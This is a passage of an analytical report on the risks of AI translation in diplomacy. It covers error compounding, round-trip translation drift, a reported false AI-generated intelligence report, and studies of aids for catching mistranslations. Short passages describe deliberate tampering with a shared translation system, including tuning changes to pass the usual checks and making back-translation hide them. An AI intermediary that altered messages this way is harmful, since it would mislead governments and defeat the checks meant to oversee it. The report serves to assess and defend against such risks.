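The 87 percent is also only the chance that an error occurs, the first of the four steps. Suppose 80 percent of critical errors are believable, half of those go uncaught, and the recipient acts on one in ten of the uncaught errors before a correction arrives. The chance of a harmful error is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0004 per message, or about 8 percent over 200 messages. These shares are guesses as well, but they show how much a government can gain by improving any one step. Catching 90 percent of believable errors instead of half would cut the 8 percent to under 2 percent.

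The calculation leaves out context and repetition. A government that cares about a deadline will probably mention it more than once, and a correct "06:00" in the second message would expose a mistaken "16:00" in the first. Replies also expose errors. If the recipient writes back "We will withdraw this afternoon as you ask", the sender can see the mistake and correct it.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a system that mistranslates a term once will often do so every time. Suppose the 200 messages come in 20 groups of ten, and the system gets either all or none of each group wrong. With the same average error rate, the chance of at least one error falls from 87 to 18 percent. But each error then affects ten messages, and a recipient who compares them will find that they agree.

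### Errors that lean in one direction

Systematic distortion can build up even if no single message is badly wrong. Suppose each translation shifts readers' rating of how threatening a message sounds by one point. Over 100 messages, random shifts up or down would largely cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of around 10 points, while shifts that always made the messages sound more threatening would add up to 100.

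Tests have found shifts in stance and modality, but they did not measure whether these shifts change officials' decisions. A government might also learn to correct for a translation system's bias if it knew the direction of that bias, just as it learns to discount the bluntness of an ambassador it has dealt with for years. A bias towards politeness would be dangerous too, because it could make a serious warning sound routine.

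### What happens when systems retranslate a message

A message may go through several systems before anyone acts on it. A Korean note to an Arab government might pass through English on its way into Arabic, and an aide might then use software to summarise the Arabic for a minister. Another official may then quote the summary in a reply, which goes back through English into Korean.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested an extreme version of this. They had small language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three sources: book summaries, film scripts and 2024 news articles. Another model then split each resulting text into separate facts and checked how many the original supported.

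Llama, a model made by Meta, repeatedly translated a news item from English into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to" £50,000 and was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, a rock had hit the bus, which was receiving $50,000 in compensation. The party at fault had become the victim, and every version was a fluent English sentence.

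Translation preserved facts best through French and worst through Thai. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy about four and a half times as fast with Thai as with French, and another model, Mistral, lost it more than five times as fast. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little Thai.

Adding languages to a chain that already went through Thai made accuracy fall only slightly faster. In one test, each round went from English through French and Thai and back to English, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the original text supported 6.3 percent of the facts in the final English version, compared with 5.4 percent when Chinese and German were added to the chain. But ten rounds meant 30 translations in the shorter chain and 50 in the longer one, far more than any diplomatic note is likely to go through.

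One test by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that the distortion can be avoided, although they call it unavoidable. They varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely word. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in English–French chains fell slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed steady. Instructions not to add, omit or change any detail also helped. Each of these tests used only Llama and 30 news articles.

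The models had seven to nine billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the systems a foreign ministry could use today. The study therefore shows how small changes can build on each other, but not how fast this would happen in diplomacy. In a more realistic chain of four steps, if each step had a 98 percent chance of preserving the condition after "unless", the condition would survive about 92 percent of the time.

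Summaries may be a bigger problem than retranslation, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The researchers found that repeated rephrasing also reduced accuracy, but they did not test summarising. Their accuracy score would not detect much of the damage anyway, because it checks only the facts that remain in the final text and would miss a condition that had been left out.

### Deliberate tampering

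The operator of an AI intermediary could also change messages on purpose. So could a dishonest employee, an intruder or a government with power over the operator. Any of them might alter a single message or make the system treat one topic differently in every conversation.

A disloyal human interpreter can also distort messages, but usually in only one meeting at a time. A change to a widely used AI translation system could affect many governments at once, and if anyone noticed a wrong word, the operator could plausibly call it an ordinary software error.

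Average error rates don't measure this risk, because a system that passes every test and gets 9,999 of 10,000 messages right may still distort the one that somebody had a reason to change. The risk is greatest when two rivals share a system that one of them, or a third country, controls. A government that runs its own system on its own computers has less to fear from outsiders, but it still has to trust the people who built and maintain it.

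### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with AI. CNN broke the story that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

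1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other signals. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
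4. The report circulated in the military, and its familiar format apparently made it look like any other.
5. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called it off.

The story rests on anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every part. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages in which CNN cites four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, two for the boarding preparations and two for the aircraft. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item or invented the cargo.

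One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is possible but is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would have angered China, but governments have made similar mistakes without going to war. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the accusation led to a bitter diplomatic dispute.

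None of these accounts mentions translation, so the incident is not evidence of a translation error, but it is good evidence for the later steps of the argument. The AI's output looked normal, the analyst did not catch the mistake, and the military came close to acting on it. Officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. Catching a mistranslation the same way would mean going back to the source text, which requires someone who can read it.

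The check caught the error only after aircraft had taken off. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no joint guidelines for catching them. One near miss does not show how often such checks succeed, because errors that officials never discover go unreported.

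### Reasons to worry less

Human translators distort messages too, sometimes in a consistent direction, as Mokry found in China's official English versions. An imperfect AI intermediary could therefore still be an improvement. But an interpreter's habits affect only the meetings they attend, whereas a popular translation system could repeat the same error in many ministries.

States also rarely depend on a single channel. They have embassies, telephone links, friendly third countries and public statements, so a government that receives a strange message through one can ask about it through another. This works best when relations are calm. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the United States and China announced their first crisis link, a secure telephone line between their leaders, in April 1998. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*,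 write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 aircraft collision near Hainan. They add that calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. Extra channels also offer less protection if the same software translates the messages on all of them.

Governments' intentions usually matter more than the wording of their messages. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced that they had agreed on "stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the word, which she calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". Two governments that want calm can accept different readings of a phrase, and a government determined to fight does not need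 a mistranslation as an excuse. A wrong word is most likely to matter when a government is undecided and has little time, which is rare but is also when leaders use hotlines.

The most convincing reply is that AI can also help catch errors. It can give a lone linguist a second opinion, or flag a word in the original that has two meanings. In Mokry's study, Google Translate and DeepL revealed almost all the significant differences. AI used this way might prevent more misunderstandings than it causes, especially where nobody would otherwise read the original. A government can get this benefit without an AI intermediary by keeping its own interpreters and using AI to check human translations.

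### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for messages about AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had already discussed giving each other early warnings of AI threats. Faithful translation would be especially important for an early warning, because the recipient might have to act quickly.

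The two governments' English announcements already differ. The wording in this table comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

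Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has started calling it "super intelligence". Both governments therefore mean the same technology, but a translation system may not treat the two terms as equivalent. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than any human, as does the usual Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng*. If software used *chaoji zhineng* to translate the "SI" in "SI incident", a Chinese official might think the message concerned a much more advanced system than it did. A human translator who followed the news would avoid this mistake, as would a system whose operator had supplied the right glossary.

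The governments also describe the change of name differently. According to the headline of webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026), Trump said Xi had agreed to it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). A government can respect a term without adopting it, and the State Council continued to write "AI". If a system translated "respects" as "accepts", the spokesperson would appear to have conceded a point that they had politely avoided.

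The announced terms do not specify whether officials will write or speak, which languages they will use, who will translate, or whether they may use AI to translate. A ChinaTechNews headline calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style", but neither government, in its published sentence about the channel, commits to the hotline's procedure, in which each side writes in its own language.

The two countries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes China's one-page statement about the summit as "light on details". Officials may have settled the language arrangements privately or left them for later.

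### What the proposals leave out

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, wrote their proposal before the September announcement. They wanted civilian agencies to run a voluntary channel and exchange routine messages over it so that it would work in an emergency. They argue that existing channels lack people with the technical knowledge to avoid misinterpreting an AI incident, and that the two governments have no shared definitions. They do not discuss translation, but an AI expert who knows only one of the languages could still misread a report.

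Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, recommends regular talks modelled on those the two militaries already hold about safety at sea. The talks would develop shared definitions and notification procedures, and officials would review past incidents. The proposal's summary does not mention translation, but the definitions and reviews could help with it. Negotiators could approve the definitions in both languages, and officials reviewing an incident could compare what one side wrote with what the other side read.

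The word *anquan*, for example, needs this treatment because it can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, an AI safety incident suggests a malfunction, while a security incident suggests an attack or a theft. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to handle malfunctions and other shared risks, but not clearly hostile acts by a state. If China reported a malfunction and the software wrote "security incident", American officials might first ask who was responsible for the attack.

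They also suggest a standard form for notifications. People from both countries could agree in advance on the translation of every heading and tick-box answer, much as the Phraselator used phrases that human translators had already recorded. The form would still need a space for anything the set answers did not cover. In an unfamiliar emergency, that space might contain the most important part of the message, and someone would have to translate it on the spot.

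## Experiments with people who read only one of the two languages

An official who reads only one of the two languages can still decide whether to use a machine translation as it is or hold it back until a linguist has seen it. Researchers have tested how well people make this choice and which aids help.

People can err by using a bad translation or by holding back a good one. Someone who rejects everything will catch every critical error, so a high catch rate means little unless the same person also accepts most good translations.

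It also matters which language the person reads. In some experiments, participants take the sender's position and can read only the source text. In others, they take the position of a navy that receives a warning and can read only the translation, which makes some of the aids useless.

### Physicians and Chinese discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 English sentences from real emergency department instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The physicians said whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers had picked sentences likely to cause trouble, and three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

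All 65 physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them judged the sentences again with a back-translation into English, also from Google Translate. The other 30 saw a quality estimation label indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each decision scores the physician's confidence divided by 5, counted as positive if the decision was correct and negative if it was wrong, and these scores are averaged over all sentences. For example, a correct decision with a confidence of 5 scores 1, and a wrong decision with a confidence of 2 scores −0.4. As a percentage, the average can range from −100 to 100.

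Quality estimation raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance.

However, back-translation worked much better than quality labels for the most dangerous errors. One mistranslated sentence told the patient how often to take two antibiotics. Of the physicians who saw a back-translation, 94 percent correctly withheld the sentence, compared with 53 percent of those who saw a quality label. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91 and 37 percent.

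The software's labels explain part of this gap. Nine translations carried a moderate, high or life-threatening risk, but the software gave only two of them its worst label. It gave two others its best label, so a physician who trusted the labels would have handed them over. The software dates from 2021, and newer quality estimation software may do better.

The back-translation group's catch rates are less impressive than they look. Its overall score hardly changed, so it must have lost on good translations most of what it gained on bad ones. Back-translation adds errors of its own, so a correct Chinese sentence can come back as odd English, which a careful physician will reject. Some of the 94 percent probably came from physicians being more suspicious of translations in general.

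The physicians also had more confidence in quality estimation, although it missed more of the dangerous errors than back-translation did. They rated how confident they would be using each aid in their clinical work, giving quality estimation 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6.

### Four aids for an English speaker

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more aids and reported both kinds of mistake. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations, first without help and then with one of four aids. Bilingual annotators had judged ten safe to share and ten in need of review. Nine of the ten that needed review contained a critical error that an LLM had inserted into a human translation. The analysis covers 72 participants, after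 excluding one who failed the attention checks.

The first group saw coloured highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation system flagged as wrong. The second read a short assessment of the translation by Llama-3 70B, an LLM from 2024. The third saw a back-translation. The fourth saw a table of questions about the text, each with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation.

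| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| LLM explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, participants caught bad translations about as often as they would have by guessing. The highlights barely helped, which is unsurprising because they marked words the participants could not read.

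The LLM's explanations helped people catch bad translations but made them slightly less willing to accept good ones. Participants also switched from a right answer to a wrong one most often when they saw an explanation, in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent with a back-translation. A current model would probably explain errors more accurately, but its wrong explanations might be even more persuasive.

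The study by Ki and colleagues gives no good reason to prefer the question table to a plain back-translation. They present the table as the most effective aid, and it did best in both columns, but the people who received it were doing better before they saw it. Their overall accuracy rose from 65.9 to 76.5 percent, while the back-translation group's rose from 60.3 to 71.6 percent, a slightly larger gain.

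Back-translation also did some harm. The participants who used it made 180 decisions about bad translations. In 37 cases it led them to reject a translation they had been willing to share. In 16 others they had correctly rejected the translation but changed their minds after seeing the back-translation, which can look right even when the translation is wrong.

Unlike the physicians, these participants became better at accepting good translations when they had a back-translation. The materials may explain the difference. The Spanish texts were human translations with an occasional planted error, so most of the wording probably showed no errors when translated back. The Chinese texts were machine translations of sentences the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

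### If bad translations are rare

Half of the Spanish translations were bad, which would be a terrible rate for a real system. The table below applies the experiment's other rates to a hypothetical office that handles 1,000 messages, ten of which have a critical error in the translation.

| | Bad translations caught | Bad translations missed | Good translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5 | 5 | 264 |
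| Back-translation | 6 | 4 | 193 |
| Question table | 7 | 3 | 150 |

With the question table, a linguist would have to check 157 messages to find seven bad ones, and three more would get through. That is still much better than having no aid, because the office catches more errors and the linguist does less work.

After a few weeks of false alarms, real staff would probably accept more messages, which would save the linguist time but let through more of the ten bad translations.

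### How AskQE works

The question table comes from AskQE, a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, designed for people who cannot read the target text. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM lists the separate facts in the source text, and a second model removes any that do not follow from it.
2. Another LLM writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence.
3. The same LLM answers each question using the source text.
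4. Google Translate translates the target text back into the source language, and the LLM answers the same questions using this back-translation.
5. Software compares the two answers to each question and averages the results.

The score is (1/N) Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ), where N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the answers to question i from the source text and the back-translation, and D measures how similar the two answers are. D can be the share of words the answers have in common, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. A low score is a warning sign, and a person can also read the answers directly.

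For the warning "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we may be obliged to respond," the LLM might ask who is to leave, by when, and what may happen if they stay. The table shows the answers it might get from the back-translation after each of the four changes discussed at the start of this report, assuming the back-translation reproduces every error accurately.

| Change in the translation | Who is to leave? | By when? | What may follow if they stay? | Score |
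|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patrol vessels | 06:00 | Response | 1 |
| "may" to "will" | Patrol vessels | 06:00 | Response | 1 |
| "unless" to "if" | Patrol vessels | 06:00 | Not stated | 0.67 |
| 06:00 to 16:00 | Patrol vessels | 16:00 | Response | 0.67 |
| "respond" to "retaliate" | Patrol vessels | 06:00 | Retaliation | 0.67 |

The wrong hour is the clearest success, because a duty officer who sees "06:00" next to "16:00" can stop the message without knowing another language. The score of 0.67 is less helpful because it is the same for three very different errors.

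The error in "if" can be caught only if the LLM reads the message strictly. The altered message mentions a response only for the case where the vessels leave, so the right answer to the third question is "Not stated". An LLM that reads loosely might infer that the threat applies to vessels that stay and answer "Response", which would hide the worst of the four errors.

The change from "may" to "will" goes undetected because none of the questions asks how certain the response is. Longer answers would not help much. "May be obliged to respond" and "will be obliged to respond" share four of their five words, so that question would score 0.8 and the whole message 0.93. Ki and colleagues likewise found that AskQE has trouble with errors that only change the intensity of an adjective or adverb. A fourth question, "Is a response certain or only possible?", would expose the change. An agency could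 add that question to every warning between governments instead of relying on the LLM to ask it.

The back-translation may also hide an error before the questions are asked. In *INVAR-Agri*, a back-translator trained on a manufacturer's own manuals often hid that a translation had weakened "must" to "should".

### How well AskQE detects critical errors

AskQE clearly separated translations with a planted spelling mistake, which scored 0.815 on average, from those with a planted change in meaning, which scored 0.496. But on biomedical translations with natural errors, the average fell only from 0.736 for the best category to 0.688 for translations with a critical error, a gap too small for any cut-off to separate the two groups well.

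Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject each biomedical translation, without human participants. AskQE's decisions matched those based on professional annotations 75.75 percent of the time. The best of the other methods, an automatic comparison of the original with its back-translation, reached 68.85 percent.

The 75.75 percent figure for AskQE is the share of translations it correctly accepted or rejected, not the share of critical errors it caught. The simulation also included a simpler rule, which rejected a translation if the number of mismatched answers passed a limit. With a limit of five, this rule was right 74.19 percent of the time, but the translations had only 3.4 questions each on average, so it can hardly ever have rejected one. Accepting almost every translation was therefore nearly as accurate as using AskQE, apparently because about three quarters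 of the translations were acceptable. With a limit of one mismatch, accuracy fell to 42.16 percent because the rule rejected too many good translations.

A more useful figure comes from the experiment with the Spanish translations, where people who used AskQE's question table caught 68.7 percent of the bad translations, nearly all of which contained a critical error. This figure measures the person and the software together, and the errors were planted, which makes them easier for AskQE to detect.

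### People who read only the translation

A back-translation does not help someone reading a message translated from a language they don't know, because it would be in that language. AskQE's questions would have the same problem, since they come from the source text. Ki and colleagues suggest that a version for recipients could translate the source text first and generate the questions from that translation, but an error in the translation could end up in the questions.

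In the museum study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors read a fictional Spanish speaker's messages in English translation and helped her retrace her steps to find something she had lost. For each message, they chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Only the second and third of the four translations contained errors. In one, *varias pantallas chicas* ("several small screens") became "several girls in glasses", and the wrong picture showed a girl wearing glasses.

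Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but they were no less confident. The 63 visitors with no Spanish at all also failed to notice obviously broken English, such as speakers "hanging from the aol" instead of a tree. Other English speakers had spotted these errors when the researchers tested the materials.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations because they had no way to check them and nothing else to go on, not because they believed them. Visitors who had lost points because of an error were more likely to try comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. Telling staff to "be careful with machine translation" may therefore achieve little unless they also have someone to ask.

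Misleading translations may also do less damage to trust than clumsy ones. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study with 89 usable responses, showed people a good, a clumsy or a misleading translation. Trust fell sharply after the clumsy one and much less after the misleading one. But the museum visitors were about as reluctant to use the tool again after an error that lost them points as after clumsy English. This may be because they were told when they had chosen wrongly, which a real recipient may never learn.

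### Deciding when to call a professional

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, penalized participants for excessive caution. The 45 participants heard passages in French and read a machine translation in English, then chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. Software used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. A right answer earned up to 12 points, with fewer points for each sentence sent to the professional, so someone who sent every sentence would get every answer right but score nothing. A wrong answer lost 6 points.

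Of the 16 passages, 11 contained a translation error that made the software answer wrongly.

| Aid | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because participants tended to send any highlighted sentence to the professional. The comparison also favored the highlights, because the highlighting software worked from a perfect English version of the speech, and anyone who had one would not need the machine translation.

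Participants with good or intermediate French improved with practice, but the 13 with only basic French did not. Those 13 also tended to ask for more professional translations than they needed. An office might reasonably accept the extra requests for a military warning, but not for every routine message. Each condition had only four or five participants with basic French, too few to show which aid suits them best.

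A second machine translation does help recipients. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested this on an intelligence task, skimming translated material to pick out what is relevant. *When Good MT Goes Bad*, a dissertation on misleading translations, describes a study of this kind in which intelligence analysts judged relevance significantly better when they had translations from two neural systems.

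Of these experiments, this one comes closest to government use, but judging relevance is easier than judging exact wording. An analyst can tell that a message is about patrol vessels and a deadline even if the translation gets the deadline wrong.

### Whether people compare carefully

Back-translation only helps a sender who compares it closely with the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to rate a translation system. Participants saw an English text next to what they believed was the same text translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had prepared these supposed back-translations in advance. Some participants saw an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT, and others saw the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored some of the missing content.

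People noticed the difference in simple stories, rating the fuller version 5.85 out of 7 and the paraphrase 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the ratings were 5.23 and 5.21, although the paraphrase had lost far more. The words it shared with the original made up 14 percent of the content words in the two texts combined, compared with 45 percent for the fuller version.

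Participants gave one rating for overall quality, so some may have noticed the missing content and still preferred the easier text. Their answers also had no consequences. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an official would catch a missing condition by glancing at the back-translation of a long diplomatic note. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence, or answering specific questions about them, would probably work better.

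*INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which back-translations made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

### How a crisis would differ

Nearly all the participants in these experiments read English, the language the tools handle best. AskQE's questions and answers are also in English. None of these experiments tested a pair like Korean and Arabic. A Korean official checking a message to an Arab government would need a good back-translation from Arabic into Korean and a model that answers questions reliably in Korean.

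The medical and public-health texts also suit the aids, because doses, dates and symptoms are good subjects for questions and a wrong answer is easy to see. None of these experiments measured whether people could detect a change in how firm a message is or whom it blames.

The errors in these experiments came from ordinary software faults or from researchers, who had no reason to make them hard to find. Someone tampering with a translation system could test each change against the usual checks and keep only those that passed. If the same system also produced the back-translation, they could make it return the original wording.

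Time pressure could make both kinds of mistake more likely. In the experiment with the Spanish translations, participants typically took 15 minutes for all 20, so they worked fast, but they lost nothing by slowing down. An officer with a warning to send before 06:00 might skip the check. Rejecting a good translation would also do more harm than it did in any of the experiments. If the officer holds back a correct warning at 05:00 and the linguist takes an hour, the recipient will not see it until the deadline.

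## Ways to check a translation when neither side reads both languages

People who share no language can still check parts of a translation. Software can confirm that every number in the source reappears in the translation, that the translation is in the right language and that nobody altered the message on the way. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language detector found that 1.2 percent of a large set of machine translations were still in English, although they had passed a format check. In two sets of maths problems, at least 98.6 percent of the numbers survived translation into every language tested.

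For the patrol-vessel message, a number check would catch "16:00" in place of "06:00" but miss "if" in place of "unless". Checking meaning requires some link between the two languages. Translation software has one, learned largely from human translations, but only bilingual readers can establish how reliable it is. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* tested an LLM scorer that needs no reference translation for a new passage. The researchers still compared its scores with 500 human judgements to find out whether the scores were meaningful. Two governments can therefore manage without a bilingual reader during a crisis, but only if bilingual people have tested their tools beforehand.

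### Why back-translation can pass a wrong translation

Back-translation checks a translation by translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original message. A wrong translation passes this test if the return translation makes the opposite mistake.

Suppose a navy writes "Your vessels should leave" and software translates it into German, where *sollten* means "should" and *müssen* means "must".

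| German version | Return step | What the sender reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sollten* (right) | Right | "should" | A good translation passes |
| *müssen* (wrong) | Right | "must" | The check catches the error |
| *sollten* (right) | Wrong | "must" | False alarm |
| *müssen* (wrong) | Wrong | "should" | The error passes |

In the last case, the recipient reads an order, while the sender sees the exact original wording in the back-translation. The false alarm can also do harm, because the sender may delay or reword a message that was fine.

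Back-translation is more likely to hide an error when the same system translates in both directions. A model that wrongly translates "should" as *müssen* ("must") may also turn *müssen* back into "should". Suppose the German version has this error once in 100 messages. If an unrelated system does the back-translation and makes the opposite error 1 percent of the time, one message in 10,000 passes the check with the wrong verb. If that system has the same flaw and reverses the error half the time, one in 200 does. The back-translation should therefore use a model from a different company.

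Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. While choosing difficult sentences, they found that leading models preserved numbers, dates and modality almost intact. This is encouraging, but each model translated in both directions, so, as they acknowledge, errors on the way back could have cancelled earlier ones and explain part of the result. The models most consistently lost information about who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed", which in a diplomatic note would hide who was responsible.

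Back-translation is better for comparing systems than for checking a single message. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, used it to rank six open models and compared the result with users' ratings of the models. The rank correlation was 0.94, which means the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. A ministry could use such a ranking to choose its software, but even the top model will sometimes mistranslate a sentence.

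Back translation has similar problems when people do the translating. Survey researchers have long used it to check questionnaires. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr studied the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey and found that the method uncovered some problems, raised quite a number of false alarms and left many problems hidden. Behr and Hanke (2019) give examples from the German version. "Campaigning" by charities came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake. But the back translation hid a problem with "depressed", which had become *depressiv*, a word that sounds more like a medical condition than a low mood, and came back as "depressed".

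### Tests that look for inconsistency

Software can also test a translation system by changing the source text slightly and comparing the translations. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a method that replaces one word in a sentence with a similar one, translates both versions and compares their grammatical structure. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus with cute people" into Chinese. But when the adjective was "tall", the Chinese translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall". Only the adjective should have changed, but the structure changed too, so the software could flag the sentence without a correct translation to compare it with.

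Starting from 200 sentences, the test found 64 problems in Google Translate and 70 in Microsoft's Bing translator. About seven in ten of its warnings were correct.

In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), the same researchers then kept a phrase constant and changed the text around it. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" adequately on its own, but it translated "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese meaning that Holmes's blood becomes bad. The test found 123 wrong translations by Google and 142 by Bing, and nearly 80 percent of the problems it flagged were real. Current systems would make far fewer errors this crude, so these counts are mainly of historical interest.

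Neither test can catch an error that a system makes every time. He and colleagues describe a German sentence on the Zurich Zoo's website that offered children free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out "on their birthday", so a family expected free entry on an ordinary day. If the software also dropped the phrase from every variant of the sentence, the translations would agree and the test would miss the error.

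For warnings, a more useful test is to change the message in a way that should change its meaning in translation. An officer could translate the patrol-vessel message once with "may" and once with "will", then check whether the two Korean sentences are identical, which requires no knowledge of Korean. If they are, the system has lost the difference between a possible response and a certain one. If they differ, the system may still have swapped the two meanings, so a difference doesn't prove that the translations are correct.

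*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a catalogue of 191 rules of this general kind for language software, including some that require the output to change. The researchers ran about 560,000 tests on three older language models, with mixed results. A failed test does not show what went wrong inside the model, so the officer can only reword the message or try another system.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

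A recipient who has the source text can run it through several systems and compare the results in their own language. If one translation has "respond" where another has "retaliate", that passage needs attention. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are accurate, because the systems may have made the same error.

Suppose a fraction c of critical errors escapes every checker, and each checker independently misses a fraction m of the rest. Then k checkers all miss a share c + (1 − c)mᵏ of critical errors. With m = 0.3, c = 0.1 and k = 2, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.181, or about 18 percent.

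| Number of checkers | No shared errors (c = 0) | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

If c is 10 percent, adding checkers cannot bring the share missed below 10 percent. A fourth checker would reduce it only from 12.4 to 10.7 percent, whereas keeping three and halving c would reduce it to 7.6 percent. An agency that already has three similar checkers should therefore look for a different kind of check.

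Even at 18 percent, two such checkers would help considerably. In 200 messages with a critical error rate of 1 percent, they would cut the chance that at least one error gets through from 87 percent to about 30 percent.

More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of good translations, independently of the others, at least one of three checkers will flag about 27 percent of them.

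### How far models' errors overlap

The best direct evidence comes from a religious text. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading models translate 1,700 passages of Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, into English. A panel of three other models judged the translations that differed most from published human ones. The panel found 150 passages in which at least one of the four models had made a major error.

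| Models with a major error in the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 132 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

Comparing the four translations would probably have revealed most of these errors, since at least one other model usually got the passage right. But two or more models made errors on the same passage 18 times, when chance would predict about four given each model's number of errors. One weak model, Grok 4.3, made 116 of the 169 errors, so the overlap among good models is harder to judge.

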